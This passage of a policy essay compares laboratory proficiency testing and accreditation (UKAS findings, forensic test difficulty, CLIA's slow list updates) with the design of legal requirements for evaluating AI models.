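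Paperwork can matter to quality even when it sounds like box-ticking. The largest group of problems in UKAS's initial assessments, 18%, concerned management documents and records. The problems with technical notes included a record that named the wrong person as having copied a hard drive, a mistake that could cast doubt on sound evidence in court.

A requirement can also increase the pressure for easy tests. The National Commission on Forensic Science tried to counter this by recommending that the Justice Department's laboratories seek tests as difficult as real casework. If enough large customers sought such tests, providers would have a commercial reason to make harder ones.

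Another risk is that the law keeps requiring the same tests after practice has changed. CLIA's original list left out troponin, which doctors use to diagnose heart attacks, and haemoglobin A1c, which they use to monitor diabetes. Neither test was routine before 1992, but both later became so (Federal Register, 2022). Regulators proposed an update in February 2019 and published the final version in July 2022. It added 29 substances and removed five, according to the State Hygienic Laboratory at The University of Iowa (2024), and was to be implemented from 1 January 2025, more than 30 years after the original rules. In 2026 federal agencies asked for comments on all the CLIA regulations by 14 September, the National Law Review reports.

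Delays like this would be much worse for AI, where a benchmark can become too easy for leading models within a year or two. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by requiring evaluation without naming the tests, as the EU's AI Act does. ISO/IEC 17025 similarly sets out what a laboratory must achieve and leaves the method open. But a flexible rule gives more discretion to whoever interprets it. In New York, employers interpreted the rule, and the city rarely checked. An accredited laboratory also has some choice of tests, but it has to defend that choice to an assessor who can withhold accreditation.
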